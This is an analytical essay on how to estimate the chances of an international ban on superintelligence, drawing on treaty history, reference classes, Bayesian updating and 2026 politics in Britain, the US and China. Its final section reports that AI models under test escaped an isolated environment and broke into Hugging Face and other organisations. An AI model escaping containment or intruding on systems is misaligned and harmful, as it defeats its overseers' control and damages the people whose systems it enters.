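Any member can still veto an agreement in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 wanted binding rules soon, but the convention that hosts the talks has 128 members and decides by consensus, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. In November, after more than ten years of discussion, the members agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument that may or may not be binding. Support from a large majority of the world's governments is therefore weak evidence that a treaty will succeed if the countries with the technology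 are in the minority.

The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed when the Soviet Union refused it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* uses such plans to show how a radical proposal can become official policy when a technology is very disruptive and world politics is in crisis. A ban on superintelligence could gain official backing in the same way. But in a step-by-step estimate, the Soviet refusal is a reason not to set too high a probability that China would agree to a ban proposed by Washington.

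States have mostly given up weapons and tests they could do without. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. The 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, and the Partial Test Ban allowed underground tests. Gas is a partial exception. It is useful because the mere threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, yet most states have avoided it because of the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind.

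### Whether treaties change what states do

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt so far to measure what treaties achieve. The team searched 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They pooled the results of 82 of these studies, covering only treaties among three or more countries. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, specified comparisons by policy field and type of enforcement in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for patterns and reported the ones they found.

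The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and health, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A large study can produce a high Z-statistic for a small effect. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence that a group of treaties had some effect than of how large the effect was.

Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such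 treaties for diplomatic credit because breaking them has few consequences.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Hoffman takes this as a sign that treaties work more through the negotiations and the norms they create than through the law itself.

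These findings are weaker evidence against an AI treaty than the review's title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties well enough to show a benefit. The review also left out two-country treaties, which include most of the American–Soviet agreements that Scharre and Lamberth count as successes. Treaties with sanctions may have had better results partly because states accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply. Still, MIRI's draft agreement starts with a small group and includes sanctions, both of which were associated with better results in the review.

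The review does not give the share of treaties that worked, so it cannot supply a base rate. The arms control database at Uppsala University, from which Wan and colleagues took 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, cannot supply one either. The 128 include only agreements that states concluded, not proposals that failed. But the database shows how rarely states accept inspection. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A forecaster who thinks a superintelligence ban needs inspectors should give more weight to the 2000s and 2010s than to the 1990s.

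Scharre and Lamberth doubt that formal verification is always necessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had none, perhaps because each navy could watch the others build their battleships. But states need some way to see whether a rival is cheating, and this may require inspectors when a country can develop the weapons in secret.

### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Governments and companies sometimes hold back from a valuable technology without any treaty. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI researchers, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated:

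| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get no credit for faster research |

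The sums for geoengineering and vaccine trials are far larger than the $10 billion market affected by the Montreal Protocol. However, the biggest reason to doubt all three cases as evidence of restraint is that it is unclear who could have captured the value, as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out. Cheaper, cleaner power saves lives across a whole population, but the company that builds the reactor cannot charge for that benefit. The actual incentive to pursue these technologies may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they have a stronger incentive to continue.

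The restraint in these cases came from social norms backed by rules. Scientists had a lot of influence while a field was small. Blocking the use of a technology also slowed its development. Nuclear reactors, for example, had been getting cheaper until opposition and regulation cut the number built after about 1970. Norms can weaken quickly. For decades, few climate scientists would study geoengineering, until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

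AI Impacts sees two obstacles to repeating this with AI. The field already has a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it. A norm that works for nuclear power can also fail for AI, because the risk from reactors grows with their number, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Italians got what they voted for when Italy gave up nuclear power, even though France kept building reactors, but a country that gave up superintelligence would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

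None of this yields a success rate either, because AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted the temptation to pursue, which excluded cases where they gave in.

### Working out a rate from few successes

Suppose a forecaster finds 30 past proposals that resemble a ban on superintelligence, and 2 of them succeeded. The simple success rate is 2/30, or 6.7 percent. With so few successes, one more would raise the rate to 10 percent and one fewer would lower it to 3.3 percent. If none had succeeded, the simple rate would be zero, but 30 failures would not prove that the next attempt cannot succeed.

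Statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior, a description of which rates seemed plausible before they looked at the cases. For the usual kind of prior, the calculation amounts to adding some imaginary successes (a) and failures (b) to the real ones:

estimated rate = (successes + a) / (attempts + a + b)

Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. This is equivalent to assuming at the start that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 2 successes in 30, the rule gives 3/32, or 9.4 percent. A Jeffreys prior puts more initial weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent. It adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 2.5/31, or 8.1 percent.

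Both estimates are very uncertain. There is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2.0 and 21.4 percent under Laplace's rule, or between 1.4 and 19.7 percent under the Jeffreys prior. Calculating the expected survival gain requires only the central estimate, because the gain rises in proportion to the chance of success. The width of the interval matters when new evidence arrives, because an estimate based on 2 successes could change a lot.

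Even these intervals are too narrow for treaties because they assume that the 30 attempts were independent. Scharre and Lamberth think that the 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and that one Cold War treaty led to the next. When one success leads to another, the two provide less evidence than two independent successes would.

Suppose the forecaster decides that only 8 of the 30 proposals are comparable, and none of the 8 succeeded. The table shows how the estimate changes with those 8 cases, and with only 2. The table also includes a sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen 1 success in 100 similar attempts.

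| Prior | Imaginary cases added | 2 successes in 30 | 0 in 8 | 0 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple rate) | None | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Laplace | 1 success in 2 | 9.4% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 successes in 1 | 8.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Sceptical | 1 success in 100 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, dropping both successes slightly raises the estimated chance of a ban, because the rule adds two imaginary cases that count for more in a smaller class. They make up 2 of 32 cases in the first calculation, 2 of 10 in the second and half in the third. For the class of 8, the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 10 percent depending on the prior. Each estimate also has a wide margin of error. With 0 successes in 8, the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 28 percent under Laplace's rule and below 21 percent under the Jeffreys prior.

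A better prior for the narrow class comes from the cases outside it. The other 22 proposals had 2 successes, which by Laplace's rule gives 3/24, or 12.5 percent. If the forecaster gives this rate as much weight as 10 closely comparable cases, it counts as 1.25 successes in 10. Adding the narrow class's 8 failures gives 1.25/18, or 6.9 percent. If the rate gets the weight of only 4 comparable cases, the result is 0.5/12, or 4.2 percent. The forecaster still has to judge how similar the cases are, but can now defend that judgement by pointing to actual treaties.

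### Choosing the reference class

A ban on superintelligence would be an arms control treaty, a ban on a profitable technology and, if governments act in time, a ban adopted before any disaster. Each description suggests a different reference class. The next table applies these classes to the ten attempts above. An attempt counts as a success if the most important countries joined a treaty and its members mostly obeyed it.

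| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Simple rate | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control treaties | Baruch Plan, test ban, non-proliferation, biological, chemical and autonomous weapons | 4 of 6 | 67% | 62.5% |
| Bans on profitable technologies | Montreal and Kyoto Protocols | 1 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Bans before any disaster | Human cloning, gene editing, autonomous weapons | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% |

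Reclassifying a single case can change these rates substantially. If the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a failure because of the secret Soviet programme, the first class drops to 3 successes in 6. The ban on blinding lasers came before armies used them widely, so it could be added to the third class. That class would then have 1 success in 4, and Laplace's estimate would rise from 20 to 33 percent. Human cloning could also count as a success, since no one is known to have cloned a human, even though the treaty failed. That depends on whether the forecaster is estimating the chance of a treaty or the chance that nobody builds the technology.

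The ideal reference class would contain only bans that covered profitable technologies and were adopted before any disaster. The table has no such case, and for 0 successes in 0 attempts Laplace's rule gives 50 percent, which comes entirely from the prior. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the proposal but leaves fewer cases to learn from, and philosophers and statisticians have no agreed rule for how far to narrow it.

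Writing down the reference class before working out its success rate is a sensible precaution, since a campaigner who tries several will be tempted to keep the most encouraging one. It also helps to define the class by features that affected past outcomes. Scharre and Lamberth point to a weapon's value, whether the rule is clear, whether states can see each other comply, and how many countries have to take part. A ban on superintelligence does fairly well on the number of countries, since it could begin with the United States and China. It does worse on clarity, because "no gas" is easy to understand but governments could argue for years over what counts as AI.

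A limit on computing power would be clearer, but Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans on new weapons work better when they prohibit a purpose, such as blinding people, than when they rely on technical details that may change. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but the ban did not mention canisters, which Germany used when it first released gas in the First World War. MIRI's draft also restricts research so that the rule can keep up with the technology, but this makes the rule more complicated. Complicated rules have worked in peacetime between two countries, as in the American–Soviet missile treaties.

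### Forgotten failures and bans nobody tried

Five of the ten attempts in the first table succeeded, but that rate is much too high for proposals of this kind because failures are easily left out, as they are in case studies of domestic campaigns. People still talk about the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and no one has counted the forgotten proposals. Scharre and Lamberth, who looked much more widely, call arms control the exception in relations between states.

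Forecasters also have to decide how to account for bans that nobody proposed. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a pledge in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. No government seriously tried that, presumably because none expected to succeed. The bans that states do propose are therefore easier to achieve than the average possible ban, and their success rate will overestimate the chances of one that most diplomats would never have proposed.

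Because campaigns for a superintelligence ban already exist, the success rate of attempted bans is more useful to a forecaster than the share of all technologies that have been banned. If states had tried to ban 10 technologies out of 100 and succeeded with 2, the success rate would be 20 percent, but only 2 percent of all technologies would be banned. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting every open letter gives far more attempts, and a much lower success rate, than counting only formal proposals by major governments.

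Lists of treaties also leave out informal restraint, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without signing an agreement. Such cases raise the chance that states might avoid building superintelligence even if they never formally ban it, so they belong in the estimate of survival without a ban.

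### The dispute over precedents

Sceptics and advocates mostly agree on what happened with past treaties. They disagree about which features of superintelligence would make its case different.

Sceptics first object that far more money is at stake in AI than in the ozone-depleting chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol. Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft, raises this objection himself in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version. He compares the $10 billion market for those chemicals with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chip maker Nvidia. The second figure is 400 times the first, but it is the value of a company rather than the size of a market, and it reflects profits that investors expect far into the future. Scher's own rough estimate is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Even that would make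 the Montreal Protocol a weak precedent, and chemical companies could also sell substitutes.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible". The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign a treaty, cheat, and catch up while American companies obey the law. (A footnote says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section on verification, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg.) They also cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, because some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

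Dodge and Hochberg's fear of cheating is reasonable, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. But they also endorse the broader view that meaningful arms control between such rivals is politically impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the Cold War treaties. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the American–Soviet limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles succeeded while the Cold War lasted. Péczeli (2024) takes a position in between, arguing that arms control can manage competition over emerging technologies but cannot limit their development. On that view, past treaty successes offer little support for a ban.

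Climate policy is another common example. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how the climate treaties had gone and called climate change a dramatically easier problem. He argued that governments that took superintelligence seriously would also see how much power it could give them, and that any agreement would be unstable because countries could break away too easily. One difference is that a country that burns more coal keeps most of the benefit and suffers only a small part of the damage, while a country that lost control of a superintelligence could be destroyed along with everyone else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes Aschenbrenner and argues that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in principle if the chance of losing control is high enough.

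The essay works this out with a simple model of two rivals. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the harm if the winner loses control, and p the chance of that. Losing to a rival's controlled AI is as bad as winning is good, and if neither side races, nothing changes. When the rival pauses, a government that races expects to get

(1 − p) × W − p × D

A government does better by pausing when p, the probability of losing control, is above W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad losing control is. This threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither government gains by breaking a pause agreement that the other obeys.

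That result does not make an agreement likely. In the same model, if the rival races, a government always does better by racing too, because the danger exists anyway and racing gives it a chance of winning. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are stable outcomes, and governments need good evidence of each other's behaviour to keep pausing. Each government's choice also depends on what its leaders believe p to be. Suppose losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and Washington puts p at 20 percent and Beijing at 5 percent. Washington would honour the agreement, but Beijing would expect to gain half the value of winning by breaking it.

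Advocates accept that a ban depends on what leaders believe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a state might take the risk if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It holds that the real danger is far greater and that leaders who understood this would want a ban to protect themselves. It cites as a precedent that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent building, because in the scenario advocates fear, that alone would cause the disaster.

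Scher and colleagues consider it practical to check for secret AI development because AI chips are scarce, expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher estimates that about three factories make almost all of the key components, so inspectors could track new chips from those factories. A data centre with 50,000 chips uses as much electricity as a town. Dodge and Hochberg also describe advanced chip manufacturing as a chokepoint, but they would use it to slow China down and don't think it could make a treaty self-enforcing.

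Scher is less confident about the rest. Smaller data centres are harder to find, methods for checking what a chip is doing are at an early stage, and he calls verifying a ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points. The scarcity of chips also helps less if researchers keep reducing the number needed. A treaty that was at first as easy to verify as the 1922 limits on battleships could then become as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons.

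## Adjusting for current politics and the time left

Base rates from past laws and treaties don't account for current conditions such as who governs in Washington and Beijing, what AI systems have recently done, and how soon superintelligence might arrive. A forecaster who starts from a base rate of 3 percent has to adjust it for recent events, and then for the number of years left in which a ban could still work.

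### How news changes the odds

A piece of news counts in favour of a policy if it is more likely in futures where the policy succeeds than in futures where it fails. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the estimate should move:

new odds = old odds × P(news | policy will succeed) / P(news | policy will fail)

Suppose a forecaster gives a ban a 3 percent chance, and the US secretary of state then endorses it. The forecaster would have expected such an endorsement by now in 40 percent of the futures where a ban eventually succeeds and in 10 percent of those where it fails. Out of 1,000 futures, a ban succeeds in 30, and 12 of those include the endorsement. It fails in the other 970, and 97 of those include it. The ban therefore succeeds in 12 of the 109 futures with an endorsement, so its chance rises to 11 percent. The forecaster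 can get the same result by multiplying the original odds of 3 to 97 by the likelihood ratio, which is 40 percent divided by 10 percent, or 4. The new odds are 12 to 97.

If the secretary of state stays silent, the ratio is 60/90 and the chance falls to 2 percent. A forecaster who adjusts for every endorsement but never for silence will overestimate the chance.

Multiplying in a separate likelihood ratio for every headline also produces estimates that are too high, because headlines often share a cause. Suppose a wave of public alarm about AI is 80 percent likely if a ban will succeed and 40 percent likely if it will fail. Once people are alarmed, an open letter, a bill and a speech by a chief executive each have a 90 percent chance of appearing. Without the alarm, each has a 10 percent chance. Each item then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.76, and multiplying the three gives about 5.5,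 which would raise the chance of a ban from 3 to 14.5 percent. But the three items are only evidence that people are alarmed, and the alarm has a ratio of 2. The correct estimate is 5.8 percent, and more letters and speeches would hardly change it.

Much of the news from September 2026 had a common cause of this kind. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, writes that over 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban three days after Jacob Coxon's public warning. He adds that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI "seized the moment" to call for slower development.

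### Support for a ban in Britain and the United States

In October 2025, AI researchers, Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists agree that the work is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, as the Labour peer Hunt explains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The signatories included Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This mix suggests that a ban need not become one party's cause. But all three had left office, so their signatures are weak evidence of what a sitting government would do.

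On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The draft behind it, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating such systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or defeat the human authorities. The government would also have to monitor and restrict the resources used to build it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* adds that the bill calls on the UK to lead an international coalition for a worldwide ban.

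In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back this bill. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, which was only a call for binding regulation. But Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. Ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Private members' bills start with about a 4 percent chance of becoming law, and a government's refusal to back one lowers that chance. Mondaq expected little progress after the second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

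Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would use a debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. In November, a House of Commons committee recommended a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a regulator would have real power over developers, but it could let them build superintelligence if it accepted their safety claims.

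By 30 November, Burnham was warning of a "tipping point" beyond which AI might improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He hopes the G20 group of the largest economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. The guardrails do not include a ban. A campaigner could argue that requiring human control would rule out any AI that nobody can control, but a government could say that better testing is enough.

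In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison sentences of up to 20 years and a commitment to seek international agreements. The ban would also cover AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

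The November elections improved those odds only slightly. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Casar had wanted the bill to be a top priority if his party won. But overriding a veto by Trump takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

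Less drastic bills have broader support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from early December that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence to release any advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift in what politicians will accept.

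### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

Some employees of AI companies support an outright ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Lawmakers may listen to these employees because they know the technology well and are criticising their own industry, though they do not speak for their employers.

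The chief executives want something different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out principles for legislation in a November essay, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists them as risk assessments, testing, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Miotti rejects "pacing" because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly would not make it less deadly. People who think extra time would help alignment research will disagree with him about the value of pacing, but he is right that it is not a ban. A company that asks for audits may still lobby hard against a law that would end its main project.

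Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Working audits could make a binding law easier to write. But they could also give politicians a reason to say no law is needed, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

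### Washington and Beijing

Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had just decided that American officials should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he was probably speaking about AI in general. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that he also rejected any international scheme to govern AI, in the same week that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

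His administration has nevertheless restricted particular models. Miotti writes in Persuasion that the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models with unusual hacking abilities, which forced the company to disable both. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. These restrictions are evidence that the US government will act against a model it considers a security threat, even under a president who dislikes regulation. They are much weaker evidence that it would give up superintelligence, since export controls are meant to preserve an American lead.

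The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name therefore does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about AI that surpasses humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

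Before Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview after the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, and said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These accounts describe limits on military use of AI but no limits on how capable companies may make it.

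MIRI hopes to build up to a ban through small steps such as sharing information, and the incident channel is one such step. But rivals can keep a hotline open for decades while they continue to arm.

### What the record adds up to

| Development | Evidence for a binding ban | Evidence for weaker measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Some | Some |
| British ban bill and the letter supporting it | Some, but the government refused | Some: ministers considered narrower action |
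| Sanders and Casar bill | Some | Some: it makes licensing look moderate |
| Employees' endorsements | Some | Some |
| Chief executives' calls for pacing | Little | Strong |
| US–China dialogue and the November agreement | Little | Some |
| White House accord | Little, and it may replace a law | Strong for voluntary audits, unclear for binding ones |
| Trump's opposition to global rules | Strong evidence against | Some evidence against |

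Suppose the forecaster starts with a 3 percent chance that the United States and China will adopt and enforce the ban from the earlier example by the end of 2031. The following ratios are invented. Because the statements, bills and endorsements largely reflect the same alarm, the forecaster treats them as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so governments could still adopt a ban in the three years after it. The forecaster thinks that even with this much alarm, a president would be refusing now in 50 percent of the futures where a ban succeeds by 2031 and in 90 percent of those where it fails. The refusal therefore has a ratio of 0.56, and the two pieces of evidence together raise the chance only from 3 to 3.3 percent.

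The deadline makes a large difference. If the ban had to be in force by the end of 2028, Trump himself would have to change his mind, or two thirds of Congress would have to override his veto. The forecaster might then expect to see his present refusal in only 10 percent of the futures where the ban succeeds, and the same 3 percent estimate would fall to 0.7 percent.

For a weaker policy, the same news can justify a large increase. Suppose the forecaster started with a 20 percent chance of a federal law requiring outside tests of frontier models by 2031. Nearly everyone in the table except Trump favours some form of testing, so the forecaster might use a ratio of 3 for the alarm and 0.8 for Trump's opposition, which raises the chance to about 38 percent.

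### Forecasts of AI restrictions

A published forecast of a ban would be a useful check on such numbers, but the 50 percent forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is for a weaker event. The answer would be yes if one American, British or European regulator held back the first release of one model by 2030, even if the developer went on to build something more powerful. The experts also answered before the incidents of July 2026.

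One suitable forecasting question is whether, by the end of 2031, the United States and China will both be bound by an agreement that prohibits training above a stated amount of computation. Forecasts of a "pause" or an "AI treaty" are not substitutes, because a six-month pause or a treaty on military AI would count as a success.

### The time left

If governments have the same chance, y, of adopting a ban in each year, the chance that they adopt one within n years is

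1 − (1 − y)ⁿ

If the chance of a ban is 2 percent a year, the chance of no ban in five years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. The chance of a ban is therefore 9.6 percent within five years and, by the same calculation, 26 percent within fifteen.

| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 53.7% | 78.5% |

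The number of years to allow depends on when superintelligence might arrive. When Coxon resigned, he said that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, governments begin delaying superintelligence in 2030. If governments have only four years, a yearly chance of 2 percent gives a total of 7.8 percent. Someone who agrees with Klainerman that present systems are nowhere near self-sustaining acceleration might allow 15 or 30 years.

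The deadline may fall before superintelligence arrives. In Persuasion, Miotti argues that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, reduce the resources needed to build it so much that nobody could monitor a ban. If he is right, even people who expect superintelligence to take a long time have to use one of the shorter periods.

The formula also overstates the chance of a ban in the early years, because governments need time to negotiate. The quickest of the six treaties in the previous section took six years to go from proposal to entry into force. If no ban could take effect in the next three years and the chance were 2 percent a year after that, the chance of a ban within five years would drop from 9.6 to 4 percent, but the chance within fifteen years would drop only from 26 to 22 percent.

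Most people are unsure when superintelligence will arrive, so they can give it a yearly chance too. Suppose a ban has a 2 percent chance each year, and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year that ends without a ban. The chance that the ban comes first is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or 17 percent. If superintelligence has only a 3 percent chance each year, the chance that the ban comes first rises to 40 percent.

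A campaign that raises the yearly chance of a ban from 2 to 3 percent raises the total chance by 4.5 percentage points over five years and 10.5 over fifteen, though the longer campaign needs ten more years of funding. More time also helps alignment research. People who expect more time may therefore think a ban is more likely than people who expect less, yet expect a smaller survival gain from it.

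### How accidents change the yearly chance

A constant yearly chance of a ban is an average over ordinary years and years with a serious accident. Suppose such an accident has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and governments have a 20 percent chance of adopting a ban in an accident year and a 1 percent chance in an ordinary year. The average is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1, or about 2 percent, and about half of that comes from accident years. If the chance of an accident rises to 15 percent a year, the average becomes 3.9 percent, and the chance of a ban within five years almost doubles, from 9.6 to 18 percent.

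There are signs that accidents are becoming more likely. British organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Most of these would be attacks by people using AI, though, and governments could respond by pursuing the attackers rather than limiting AI.

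An accident can also come too late. If the first serious one happens a few months before superintelligence, governments will not have time to negotiate, and if it is the catastrophe itself, nobody can learn from it. Preparation can shorten the delay between an accident and a ban. In the example, having a treaty text and willing sponsors ready might raise the chance of a ban in an accident year from 20 to 30 percent. That would add half a percentage point to the average yearly chance of a ban, about as much as raising the chance in every ordinary year from 1 to 1.5 percent.

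### Whether the 2026 incidents led to law

The summer of 2026 is a small test of whether warnings produce laws. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached four other services, that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and that a Meta model hacked another company. In a July article, Sobel called recent events "an early warning shot".

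Politicians responded within weeks. Ten House members from both parties cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders' office gave the incidents as a reason for his bill. By early December, Washington and London had responded with bills, a voluntary accord, a reporting channel and proposals for the G20, none of which was a binding law on AI developers. Mondaq reports that the British government rejected a "kill switch" for AI models in emergencies.

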